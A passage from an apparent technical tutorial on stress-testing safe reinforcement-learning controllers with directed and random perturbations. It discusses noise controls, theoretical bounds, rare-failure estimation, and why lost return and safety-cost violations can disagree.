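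Milosevic and colleagues checked this condition on Safety-Gymnasium. The HalfCheetah speed task roughly met it, and the two methods they had trained for survival had mean costs of 1.6 and 0.2. In CarButton, where a car has to press buttons among obstacles, the profile had the right shape but the wrong height, and the same methods had mean costs of 303 and 311. The mismatch may not fully explain these high costs, since none of the methods they compared met the cost limit of 25 on CarButton within a million training steps. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee staying within a cost budget or being safe at every step.

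A tester can set a different rule for each danger by using separate cost functions. For example, battery use could have a limit on its average, while contact with a person has a limit of zero.

A limit of zero is harder to verify than an average limit because no finite test can show that a violation is impossible. If 128 independent episodes include no violations, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation in any one episode is still about 2.3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation. The chance of a violation also depends on episode length. If a policy has a constant, independent 0.1% chance of a violation on each step, about 26% of 300-step episodes will include at least one, compared with 86% of 2,000-step episodes.

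## Showing that a perturbation caused the unsafe state

To separate the effect of an adversary's chosen perturbation from that of ordinary sensor noise, a tester runs one fixed policy under several conditions that differ only in the perturbation. A rise in cost over clean runs doesn't show that the adversary chose well, because noise of the same size may raise the cost just as much.

### The test, step by step

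1. Freeze the policy.
2. Fix the random seeds (the numbers that determine the simulator's chance events), so that every condition begins from the same starting states.
3. Run the policy without a perturbation and record its cost.
4. Choose what to perturb: the observation, the action, the physics or the starting state.
5. Set the budget ε and state its units.
6. Run the policy with random noise of that size.
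7. Run it with a directed perturbation of the same size, which an optimiser chooses in order to cause harm.
8. Report each increase in cost with its uncertainty.

If $\bar C$ is the mean episode cost in a condition, the tester needs these differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{noise}}=\bar C_{\text{noise}}-\bar C_{\text{clean}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{directed}}=\bar C_{\text{directed}}-\bar C_{\text{clean}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{choice}}=\bar C_{\text{directed}}-\bar C_{\text{noise}}$$

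If $\Delta_{\text{directed}}$ is clearly above zero, the perturbation caused violations. $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ measures how much of that effect came from choosing the perturbation well, since noise of the same size would have caused the rest.

Shared seeds let the tester compare the conditions start by start. Suppose a perturbation raises the cost by an average of 12 over 50 starts, and the increase has a standard deviation of 40 across starts. The standard error is $40/\sqrt{50}$, or about 5.7, so the 95% interval for the average increase runs from roughly 1 to 23. The perturbation probably raised the cost, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

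The disturbance needs its own random number generator, or it may change the simulator's other random events. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on controllers that plan ahead, uses a separate generator for the disturbances in all its tests. It uses a single seed, which makes the tests repeatable but covers only one set of random draws.

The adversary should also be tested from starting states it has not seen. Fan and colleagues recorded their demonstrations on 20 seeds and, on the car and drone tasks, ran the attacks on 50 different seeds. Their main comparison has only one policy per task, so its 50 episodes don't show how another policy trained by the same method would behave. Liu and colleagues tested policies from five training runs, with 50 episodes each, which gives some idea of how much policies vary.

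### Choosing what to disturb, and by how much

The same procedure works for disturbances anywhere in the control loop. *safe-control-gym* (2021) introduced a benchmark of the same name that supports such disturbances. Its configuration files record the constraints and disturbances so that another laboratory can repeat the experiment with an identical set-up.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, used such a suite on a cart that balances a pole. They trained policies with four learning methods in undisturbed conditions, then disturbed one part of the loop at a time:

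| Part disturbed | What changed | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The measured position, angle and their rates of change | m, rad, m/s, rad/s |
| Action | The force on the cart | newtons |
| Dynamics | A tap on the top of the pole | newtons |

They also varied how the disturbance changed over time. A constant disturbance that began two steps into the episode did much more damage than random noise. Disturbing the observation for only two steps had little effect, even with very large values, but a repeating sawtooth wave soon reduced the score to zero. A tester should therefore report how a disturbance changes over time as well as its size.

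The corridor car suggests why. If its speedometer reads 0.3 too low at every step, the car settles at 2.2 metres per second. If the error varies randomly between −0.3 and +0.3, the policy opens the throttle on one step and eases off on the next, so much of the effect cancels out.

Glossop and colleagues concluded that their policies withstood disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. This comparison depends on the disturbance ranges they chose, because a force in newtons and an angle in radians have no common scale. Their ranges ran from levels at which most policies succeeded to levels at which all failed.

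Their experiment also measured performance, not safety. The score was the average reward per executed step over 25 episodes, all from one starting state. If the pole falls after 30 steps and ends the episode, the score counts only those 30 steps and can overstate how well the policy did. The fixed start makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how the policies would do from other starts.

Units can be ambiguous even when a paper reports them. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* scales its observation noise by a standard deviation calculated for each episode, so the same setting can produce different absolute errors in different episodes. It also applies a "sustained force" in several environments, but one simulator has no setting for that force, so the software changes the robot's speed directly instead. The paper treats the two effects as equivalent. Testers should still report how the software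 applied a disturbance, because two disturbances with the same name may work differently.

### What a directed perturbation optimises

To produce a directed perturbation, the adversary needs an objective to maximise. Three common objectives appear below, where $s$ is the true state and $\tilde s$ is the altered state that the policy observes, which must stay within ε of $s$.

| Attack | What it maximises | Access it needs |
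|---|---|---|
| Maximal action difference | $D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big]$ | The policy network |
| Maximum cost | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$ | The policy network and its cost critic |
| Maximum reward | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]$ | The policy network and its reward critic |

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities change. A *critic* is a network, usually trained alongside the policy, that estimates the future cost ($Q_c$) or reward ($Q_r$) after an action. Zhang and colleagues designed the maximal-action-difference attack to work without a critic because they found that relying on one could be impractical or weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues proposed the other two attacks for safety tests.

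The maximal-action-difference attack has no preferred direction. For a policy with a single action that follows a bell curve with mean μ and fixed spread σ, its objective is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\big(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Squaring the action difference removes its sign, so if the corridor car's throttle responds equally to errors in either direction, a speedometer that reads 0.3 too high gets the same score as one that reads 0.3 too low, even though the high reading makes the car brake. The maximum-cost attack would choose the low reading, and so would the maximum-reward attack, because this car earns reward for speed. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that the maximal-action-difference attack induced fewer violations than random noise on their Car-Circle task.

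An attack that uses the policy's own network shows that a weakness exists, but an outsider without access to that network may be unable to exploit it. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of access on their wheeled robot with a version of the maximal-action-difference attack. With access to the policy network, the attack drove the robot off the track in all five segments, with a mean corrected cost of 83.9%. With a substitute network, it drove the robot off the track in four of ten segments, and the cost was 34.7%.

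A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because the attack may be poor, and more access does not guarantee a stronger one. On the same robot, a maximum-cost attack that used the policy's cost critic caused only three exits in ten segments. Fan and colleagues found that the critic's estimates hardly changed within the budget, and that following them mostly made the robot slow down. The critic also estimated the cost of a state rather than an action, because the published version of the attack didn't work with this policy. A tester who tried only this attack might have concluded that the robot was fairly robust, even though Fan and colleagues' own attack, with the same budget and less access, drove it off the track in 17 of 19 segments.

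### How much damage random noise does

Fan and colleagues' 2026 ablation shows why a test needs a noise control. (An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes.) Their attack tries to bring the policy to states that a learned constraint marks as unsafe. For the ablation, they shuffled the labels in the constraint's training data and trained it again, three times in all. The optimiser then searched just as hard, but for a meaningless target. This table gives mean episode cost at a budget of 0.10, with 20 episodes per entry:

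| Task | No perturbation | Uniform random noise | Scrambled constraint | Recovered constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

On CarCircle, the full attack raised the cost by 100.0 over the clean runs. Random noise alone raised it by 38.4, so more than a third of the increase required no optimisation by the adversary. Optimising towards a meaningless target added another 13.7, and replacing that target with the learned constraint added the remaining 47.9. A tester who compared only the clean runs with the full attack would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the learned constraint.

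More surprisingly, the scrambled constraint produced a cost of 83.9 in DroneRun, well below the 128.8 from random noise. The optimiser may have kept pushing the drone in one harmless direction, while random noise disturbed it in every direction. The ablation doesn't test this, but it shows that an optimised perturbation can do less harm than noise.

In the ablation, the adversary could use the policy's network. The full attack could not, and its mean cost on DroneRun at the same budget was only 65.6, about half that of random noise in the ablation. Fan and colleagues report that the full attack did worse than matched random noise in three of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In those cases, the attack still caused more violations than occurred in clean runs.

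The table reports only means, so the gap of 13.7 on CarCircle could be due to chance. The noise is also a mild control. It is uniform between −ε and +ε, so its typical size is $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$, or about 58% of the budget. The attack takes up to 25 steps of 0.05ε, so it can push every reading to its limit. Fan and colleagues' main comparison therefore includes a harsher control, which shifts every reading by exactly ε in a random direction.

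In the robot tests with the budget doubled to 0.20, one version of the random noise matched the attack more closely, with the same largest change and the same overall size (the square root of the summed squares). The robot never left the track in the nine segments with random noise, and its cost stayed at 7.9% to 9.0%, close to the clean figure of 9.4%. It left the track in all nine segments with the directed attack. This is strong evidence that the perturbation's direction mattered and that its size alone was not enough to drive the robot off the track.

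Changes in a robot's battery, its tyres or the lighting during the day can also complicate a physical test. Fan and colleagues ended each session with an unperturbed run and treated comparisons within a session as their controlled evidence. But they did not alternate the conditions, so a gradual change during a session could still have affected some conditions more than others. Alternating them in random order would have been better.

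Any attack that pushes a policy far from its normal behaviour might cause violations by accident, so another control tests whether the adversary needs information about safety. Fan and colleagues replaced the learned constraint with three simpler scores, which measured only how unusual a state was compared with the demonstrations. The learned constraint produced a higher cost than the best of these scores in nine of the 12 combinations on the car and drone tasks. For those nine, the intervals they calculated for the difference by resampling matched episodes excluded zero.

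### Why the theoretical bound doesn't replace the test

It would save time if a tester could calculate the possible damage without running the attack. Liu and colleagues' bound on the damage from a perturbation in one state, which appeared earlier, is

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L$ is the policy's sensitivity to its observation, $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest chance of a violation on the next step. Liu and colleagues interpret the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep a policy away from unsafe states.

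The term has almost no effect on the number. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, $C_m=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound becomes $0.1\,(p_s+99)$:

| Situation | $p_s$ | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| No action can cause a violation on the next step | 0 | 9.9 |
| An even chance of one under the worst action | 0.5 | 9.95 |
| The worst action is certain to cause one | 1 | 10.0 |

The extra cost depends on $V_c^\pi(s')$, the policy's expected cost after the next state $s'$. The cause is that Liu and colleagues' proof replaces this value with its maximum, $C_m/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of violating the limit at every step forever. The bound therefore assumes the same worst case whether the car is next to a wall or in the middle of an empty hall.

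If the tester knows that the policy's expected future cost is at most $U$ from any state it could reach next, the same proof gives a bound of $2L\varepsilon(p_sC_m+\gamma U)$. With $U=2$ and the other values unchanged, this bound rises from about 0.20 to 0.30 as $p_s$ goes from 0 to 1, so it now depends noticeably on the distance from danger. But the tester would have to study the policy to establish $U$, and the bound was meant to make that unnecessary.

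The value of $L$ is also a problem. At $L=10$, the bound lies between 99 and 100, while the highest discounted cost any policy could incur is 100. A deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action for the same observation, generally has no finite $L$. This is because the bound measures change by comparing probabilities, so two actions chosen with certainty count as completely different even if they are almost identical.

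Liu and colleagues also derive a bound for perturbing a whole episode, where κ is the cost limit that the clean policy respects:

$$\kappa+2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With the original values, the part after κ is at least 20,592, more than 200 times the highest possible cost. It falls below 100 only when $L\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.0025. A tester can't use either bound to determine whether a particular perturbation caused a violation.

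### Changing where the policy starts

A tester can also change the system's starting state slightly while leaving the observations accurate. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* did this in 2020. The experiment took states from safe runs, changed each one by at most ε, and let the policy continue from there. It compared random changes with *Bayesian optimisation*, which searched for the run with the smallest safety margin by using a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next one.

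| Policy | ε | Unsafe runs, random changes | Unsafe runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (TRPO) | 0.001 | 1.71% | 1.97% |
| HalfCheetah (ACKTR) | 0.02 | 0.90% | 14.54% |
| Ant (PPO) | 0.0075 | 1.47% | 11.78% |
| Pendulum (DDPG) | Benchmark's own range | 0.03% | 8.72% |
| F-16 aircraft (PPO) | Benchmark's own range | 0.01% | 2.60% |

The letters in brackets name the learning method. Guided search found violations far more often than random changes on the pendulum, but it barely helped on this Hopper policy. For each state, the search ran ten random trials and then 30 guided ones, so the percentage in the last column depends partly on how well and how long it searched, and is not the probability that a policy will fail in use.

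The choice of ε also affects the results. For the walking robots, the experiment began with ε at 0.001 and raised it in steps of 0.0005 until 1,000 random trials produced at least one violation for every policy on that robot. This is a reasonable way to choose a budget when the benchmark doesn't supply one. But it guarantees that random changes will cause some violations at that budget, so observing them is not a separate finding.

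The 2020 paper acknowledges that some of its changed starts may be lost states, from which no policy could recover. In that case, the changed start caused the violation, and the policy's later decisions made no difference. However, a backup controller prevented at least 82.6% of the attacks on every benchmark, so those violations were avoidable. The rest may have been unavoidable, or the backup controller may have made mistakes.

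A more recent test comes from Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. They used the video game Overcooked, where one policy controls two cooks who prepare and deliver soup. Before each game, the adversary could make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The budget was therefore a number of changes, which is easier to interpret than a distance in sensor units. The table gives average scores and standard errors for policies that had learned by playing with copies of themselves, after some extra training:

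| Kitchen layout | Nothing added | Random changes | Directed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 ± 16.2 | 88.4 ± 12.8 | 36.8 ± 6.3 |
| Cross | 399.5 ± 11.6 | 36.1 ± 8.2 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 ± 7.8 | 54.1 ± 8.4 | 39.4 ± 6.3 |

In the Cross kitchen, random changes caused a drop about 92% as large as the directed attack did. The policies evidently did poorly with almost any unfamiliar object on the counters. In Double Rings, the averages for random and directed changes differ by 14.7. That is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference if the two averages are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

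Wang and Liu's search also ignored changes that often arose in normal play, since a policy would already be adapted to them. When they applied the same filter to random changes, the filtered changes lowered reward more than unfiltered ones. Filtered random changes are the fairer control because they differ from the attack only in lacking the search. All these scores measure lost reward, so the experiment is useful here for its controls but isn't evidence of safety violations.

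### Whether a failure exists and how likely it is

A single violation under a directed perturbation proves that a failure exists within the budget. It doesn't show how often the policy would fail under ordinary conditions, because the adversary searched for the failure. Random testing can estimate that frequency, but may need a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems. It reports that ordinary random testing can miss failures entirely, sometimes even when testing uses as much computation as training did. The paper proposes an adversarial search that still gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and tests the method on a simulated humanoid and a driving task.

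The standard way to get such an estimate is to sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a starting condition $x$ in ordinary use, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester chooses it. After $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

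Suppose the floor is wet in one run out of 1,000, and the corridor car crashes in half of the wet runs and never on a dry floor. The true probability of a crash is 0.0005, so there is a 61% chance that 1,000 ordinary runs would include no crash. If the tester makes the floor wet in half of the runs, about 250 of the 1,000 will end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by $0.001/0.5=0.002$, which gives an estimate of $250\times0.002/1{,}000=0.0005$. Without this weighting, the tester would report a crash rate of 25%.

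The correction works only if the tester has some chance of selecting every condition that can cause a failure. If the car also crashed with the lights off and the tester never turned them off, the estimate would leave out those crashes. The tester also has to know $p(x)$, which is possible for a simulated floor but harder for a real building.

For deliberate tampering, there may be no sensible $p(x)$. Random noise might produce a harmful pattern of sensor errors once in a million episodes, but an attacker who knows the pattern can use it every time. Testing for faulty sensors therefore requires an estimate of how often failures occur, while testing for sabotage requires determining whether an attacker could find and produce a failure within the budget.

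## Why lost return and safety violations can disagree

The corridor car now has a longer run of 300 steps and a lower speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. Its reward still equals its speed, and each step over the limit incurs a cost of 1. In clean runs it holds 1.4 metres per second. The table compares those runs with two failures that a perturbation might cause.

| | Speed (m/s) | Return | Cost |
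|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1.4 | 420 | 0 |
| The car stalls | 0.2 | 60 | 0 |
| The car speeds | 1.6 | 480 | 300 |

A tester who measured harm by lost return would rate the stall as severe and the speeding as an improvement, while one who measured safety violations would find nothing wrong with the stall and give the speeding the worst possible binary score. Both measurements would be correct, but they conflict because the car earns reward for exceeding the speed limit.

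Many benchmark tasks deliberately reward unsafe behavior. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's Run and Circle tasks, for example, a robot can earn more reward by speeding or by leaving the permitted area.

### Why a higher return can require a violation

Liu and colleagues turned this conflict into a definition. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the cost limit $d$. A policy π is *tempting* if

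$$J_r(\pi)>J_r(\pi^*)$$

and a task is a *tempting problem* if at least one such policy exists. Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit. To prove it, suppose that a tempting policy respected the limit. It would then be one of the candidates for $\pi^*$, so its return could be no higher than that of $\pi^*$. But a tempting policy has a higher return by definition, which is a contradiction.

For the corridor car with a cost limit of zero, the best safe policy holds 1.5 metres per second and earns a return of 450. A return of 480 therefore means the car exceeded the speed limit on at least one step, even if nobody recorded its speed.

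The same argument applies to a perturbed policy. The perturbation maps each true state to an altered observation, and the network maps that observation to an action, so together they form a new policy. If an adversary perturbs $\pi^*$ and raises its expected return, the new policy is tempting and must exceed the cost limit. The maximum-reward attack described earlier is based on this reasoning. Liu and colleagues call it counter-intuitive because it has the same goal as ordinary training.

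The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- **The policy is optimal.** The car in the table is not, because it earns 420 when it could safely earn 450. If its speedometer reads 0.05 too low, it drives at 1.45 and earns 435 without a violation.
- **The budget is large enough to raise the return.** If the throttle barely responds to sensor errors of size ε, the adversary may gain nothing, and the theorem then makes no prediction.
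- **The task is tempting.** If the reward stopped rising at 1.5 metres per second, no policy could earn more than 450, and an adversary that maximised return would have no reason to make the car speed.

The proof also assumes that $\pi^*$ is optimal over a set of policies that includes the perturbed policy. This holds if the set contains every possible mapping from states to actions. It can fail if $\pi^*$ is only the best small network of its size, because that network may miss some reward available without safety violations, which a perturbed version could collect.

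The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a policy can exceed the cost limit without earning more than the safe optimum. Suppose the car can reach 3 metres per second and the cost limit is 25. Ignoring the time it takes to change speed, the best safe policy drives at 3 metres per second for 25 steps and at 1.5 for the other 275, which earns 487.5. The speeding car in the table earns 480, so it is not tempting, but its cost is 300.

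The cost limit therefore helps determine whether a task is tempting. Because costs add up over steps, a task can be tempting even when the limit is above the largest cost of a single step. In the corridor, the largest one-step cost is 1, but a limit of 25 still rules out speeding all the way. Only a limit of 300 or more would allow every policy. Liu and colleagues overlook this when they write that a limit above the largest one-step cost guarantees that a task is not tempting, since every policy would then comply.

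Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost equal to the limit, provided that a policy may choose at random between two ways of driving before each episode. With a limit of 25, a car that always holds 1.5 earns 450 and stays under the limit. If it instead drove at 1.6 in one episode out of 12, its expected cost would rise to 25 and its expected return to 452.5. Any policy whose expected cost is below the limit can be improved in this way, so it can't be optimal. A perturbation that raises an optimal policy's expected cost even slightly therefore puts it over the limit.

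### What happened to trained policies

Trained policies are rarely optimal, so the theorem alone doesn't predict how an attack will affect them. Liu and colleagues tested cars, drones and four-legged Ants on the Run and Circle tasks. They trained the policies without perturbations, using PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 5, then froze the networks and used the same environment seeds for every attack. Each entry below gives average return, then average cost, over five training runs with 50 episodes each. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

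| Task | Clean | Maximal action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 501 / 0.0 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 351 / 48 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 692 / 7.1 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 181 / 4.9 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 265 / 42 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
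| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 178 / 4.9 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Car-Run behaves almost exactly like the corridor car. Its return rose by 11% while its cost went from nearly zero to 184. The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks had the same effect there, as expected if the fastest way to earn reward is also the fastest way to break the limit. The maximum-reward attack also raised the average return on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, though the gain on Ant-Run was under 2%.

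On Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack lowered return by a third and still raised the cost to 89. The task's reward formula suggests a reason. Apart from a term specific to each robot, it is

$$r=\frac{x v_y-y v_x}{1+\left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\right|}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the car's coordinates, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its speeds along the two axes, and $R$ is the radius of the circle. The numerator rewards movement around the centre. The denominator reduces the reward as the car strays from the circle, so at a distance of 1 metre the same numerator earns half as much. The cost depends only on whether the car's sideways position is outside the boundary. A perturbation that pushes the car both out of bounds and off the circle therefore lowers return and raises cost at once. In Run, by contrast, the reward is the reduction in distance to a faraway target, so going faster in the right direction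 always earns more.

The Drone-Circle result is harder to explain, because an attack meant to raise return cut it from 707 to 122. In principle this shouldn't happen, because the adversary can always leave an observation unchanged. The *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, also guarantees that choosing an action at least as valuable as the usual one in every state can't reduce the expected discounted return. This reasoning assumes exact value estimates and a search that finds the best perturbation. The attack used a learned reward critic and a limited search, and errors in either could have led it to choose actions that lowered the return. Discounting might account for a small fall in the undiscounted return, but hardly for one this large. Liu and colleagues say, when discussing mixtures of the two critic-based attacks, that performance depends heavily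 on the quality of the learned critics.

The maximal-action-difference attack, which uses no critic, had a higher average cost on Drone-Circle (42 compared with 20). Costs varied widely between episodes, and with only five trained policies, a repeat experiment might not give the same order. Early crashes, which lower total cost, could also have affected the comparison.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in policies trained with other methods, but the theorem doesn't explain one of their results. On Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack raised the return of FOCOPS policies from 304 to 383 and their cost from zero to 49. In clean runs on the same task, PPO-Lagrangian policies earned a return of 447 and stayed within the cost limit, with an average cost of only 1.3. The perturbed FOCOPS policies therefore earned less than a safe policy could, so they were not tempting by the formal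 definition.

### When an attack on return improves safety

The maximal-action-difference attack can produce the opposite disagreement. On Car-Circle it cut the average return by 60%, but the average cost stayed at 4.9, just within the limit of 5. On Car-Run it lowered the return and slightly reduced the cost. Liu and colleagues conclude that this attack is effective at reducing reward but not at raising cost, and suggest that losing reward may keep a robot away from dangerous areas. That fits the results for the cars and the Ants but not the drones, whose costs rose to 48 and 42.

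A more direct test is an attack that minimises reward. Liu and colleagues ran one on four of the tasks. On Car-Run it reduced the return to 497 with no violations at all, and on Ant-Run it reduced the return to 498 with an average cost of 0.03, lower than in clean runs. Comparing two attacks on Drone-Run makes the problem with return plain:

| Attack on Drone-Run | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 346 | 0 |
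| Minimum reward | 265 | 0 |
| Maximal action difference | 351 | 48 |

A tester who looked only at return would consider the minimum-reward attack serious and the other attack harmless. But by the task's safety rules, the drone was safe under the minimum-reward attack and, if each violation counted as 1, broke a limit on roughly half of its 100 steps under the other.

If losing reward keeps a robot out of danger, an adversary should cause more violations by waiting until the robot is already near danger. Liu and colleagues tested this with an *adaptive* version of the maximal-action-difference attack, which perturbs only the states with the highest predicted cost. On Car-Circle, the cost rose from 4.9 under the original attack to 22 under the adaptive one, and the return recovered from 181 to 407, which supports their explanation for that task. On Drone-Run, however, the adaptive version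 reduced the cost from 48 to 1.8. The original attack evidently raised the cost there mostly by perturbing states for which the cost critic predicted a low cost, or states that led to danger only later.

### Attacks that leave the return intact

An attack that preserves return may also be harder to notice. Liu and colleagues call an attack *stealthy* if the expected return under attack is at least as high as in clean runs. They argue that an operator can usually monitor progress, speed or distance to a goal, while safety signals may be sparse and appear only after a collision. For example, a delivery vehicle that arrives early probably won't attract the attention that a late one would.

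This definition assumes that nobody checks for unusually good results. On Car-Run, the clean return had a standard deviation of only 1.1. The attack raised the average by 64, or nearly 60 standard deviations, so a monitor that checked for changes in either direction would detect it immediately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-sided definition would be stricter, but consider it hard to set a threshold for performance that is too good. For a policy this consistent, the threshold could be based on the variation in clean runs.

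A two-sided monitor would have more difficulty with the 2026 driving experiment by Fan and colleagues. They tested three attack budgets on the MetaDrive map where the only cost was for exceeding 10 kilometres per hour. Without an attack, the car had an average return of 256.5 and a cost of 0.01. Under attack, the average returns were 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7, the lowest only 4% below the clean figure, while the cost rose from 7.7 at the smallest budget to 11.9 at the largest.

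These numbers come from 50 episodes with one policy on one map. A cost of about 12 is modest for a drive of up to 1,001 steps and is below the limit of 25 that many benchmarks use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that return can fail to reflect an increase in violations, but weaker evidence that it can fail to reveal a dangerous policy.

On their version of the drone corridor task, with 300-step episodes, the return gave a misleading picture of how damage grew with the budget:

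| Budget ε | Return | Return lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 1,137 | – | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 829 | 308 | 8.7 |
| 0.20 | 964 | 173 | 256.1 |

Quadrupling the budget made the attack 44% less harmful when measured by lost return, but almost 30 times as harmful when measured by cost. At the small budget, the perturbation seems mostly to have disrupted the drone's flight. At the large budget, it made the drone break its limits on most steps while recovering some of the lost reward. Fan and colleagues emphasise that return rose with the budget, but it never reached its level without an attack, so this attack would not count as stealthy under Liu and colleagues' definition.

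Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the preservation of return an explicit requirement. They studied teams of policies and let the adversary perturb the observations of only some members. Its goal was to maximise the team's cost subject to

$$J_r(\text{attacked team})\ \ge\ J_r(\text{clean team})-\eta$$

where η is the loss of return that a monitor would tolerate. In their experiments, η was zero.

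Zhu and colleagues' attack, MinMax, first chooses harmful actions for the compromised policies, assuming the other team members will adjust their actions to limit the damage. It then searches for small perturbations that make each compromised policy choose an action close to its assigned one. One version scores the team's actions with a cost critic, and the other uses a reward critic. Neither stage enforces the return requirement, so Zhu and colleagues could only check afterwards whether an attack had met it.

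They tested four learning methods on a simulated hand-manipulation task with six policies. These are the results for two of the methods when the adversary perturbed three policies with a budget of 0.06:

| Attack | MAPPO-Lag: return / cost | MACPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 / 0.0 | 526.3 / 66.1 |
| Random noise | 597.4 / 0.0 | 497.4 / 128.8 |
| Maximal action difference | 614.7 / 0.0 | 507.3 / 97.6 |
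| Maximum cost | 623.5 / 18.6 | 528.0 / 122.6 |
| Maximum reward | 641.0 / 9.4 | 550.7 / 117.9 |
| MinMax with cost critic | 626.6 / 21.4 | 537.6 / 129.8 |
| MinMax with reward critic | 653.1 / 12.9 | 567.2 / 122.5 |

Random noise caused the largest loss of return in both columns, but it caused no violations with MAPPO-Lag. Every attack that used critics raised both the average return and the cost. Both versions of MinMax kept the average return at or above its clean level with all four learning methods, whether one, two or three policies were compromised.

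The margin was often small. MAPPO-Lag's return under the cost-critic version of the attack was 7.9 above the clean average, with a standard deviation of 37. That difference is too small to show that the attack raised the return, and a monitor tracking return could hardly detect it in ordinary operation.

With MACPO, random noise raised the cost to 128.8 and the optimised attack, MinMax, raised it to 129.8. Standard deviations were above 40, so MinMax was no more dangerous than random noise in this setting. The return was 40 points higher under MinMax, which would make the attack harder to notice. With MAPPO-Lag, however, the choice of perturbation did affect the safety violations.

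### When the measures agree

Return and safety cost often agree when a violation ends the episode. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps, and a fall adds 1 to the safety cost and ends the episode. A perturbation that makes it fall at step 400 reduces the return from 1,000 to 400 and raises the cost from 0 to 1. The robot can't gain reward by falling, so the safest policy also has the highest return.

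The wheeled robot that Fan and colleagues drove around an indoor track had a reward of this kind:

$$r_t=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{v_t}{0.36}\right\}-10\,e_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and $e_t$ is 1 on the step when the robot leaves the track, which ends the segment. A robot that leaves the track loses 10 points and all future reward. The median segment under the attack lasted 93 steps, so by this formula it could earn at most 83, compared with 300 for a full segment at the speed limit. Both return and the share of robots that left the track would have revealed this failure.

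The minimum in the formula also removes most of the incentive to speed, because the robot earns no extra reward above 0.36 metres per second, which is exactly the speed limit. Other designers could easily do the same wherever the limit and the reward apply to the same quantity. This protects against an adversary that maximises reward, but not against one that maximises violations directly.

Ending the episode does not make the measures agree if dangerous behaviour earns enough reward first. Return favours a safe policy that earns $r_s$ per step for $H$ steps over a risky one that earns $r_u$ per step and crashes at step $T$ only if

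$$r_u\,T<r_s\,H$$

Suppose a crash ends the corridor car's episode. The car earns 420 by driving at 1.4 metres per second for 300 steps. At 3 metres per second, it earns 450 if it crashes at step 150 and 300 if it crashes at step 100. Compared with the slower drive, the later crash raises return and the earlier one lowers it. The later crash would also lower return if the penalty for crashing were larger, or if the episode were longer and the car lost more reward by ending it early.

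Liu and colleagues point out that if only the final policy has to be safe, training on a task without tempting policies doesn't require a cost signal, because maximising reward is enough. No perturbation can raise the return of the best policy in such a task, but a tester still needs the cost signal, because a robot can get a low return either by crashing or by just standing still.

### Benchmarks that score only performance

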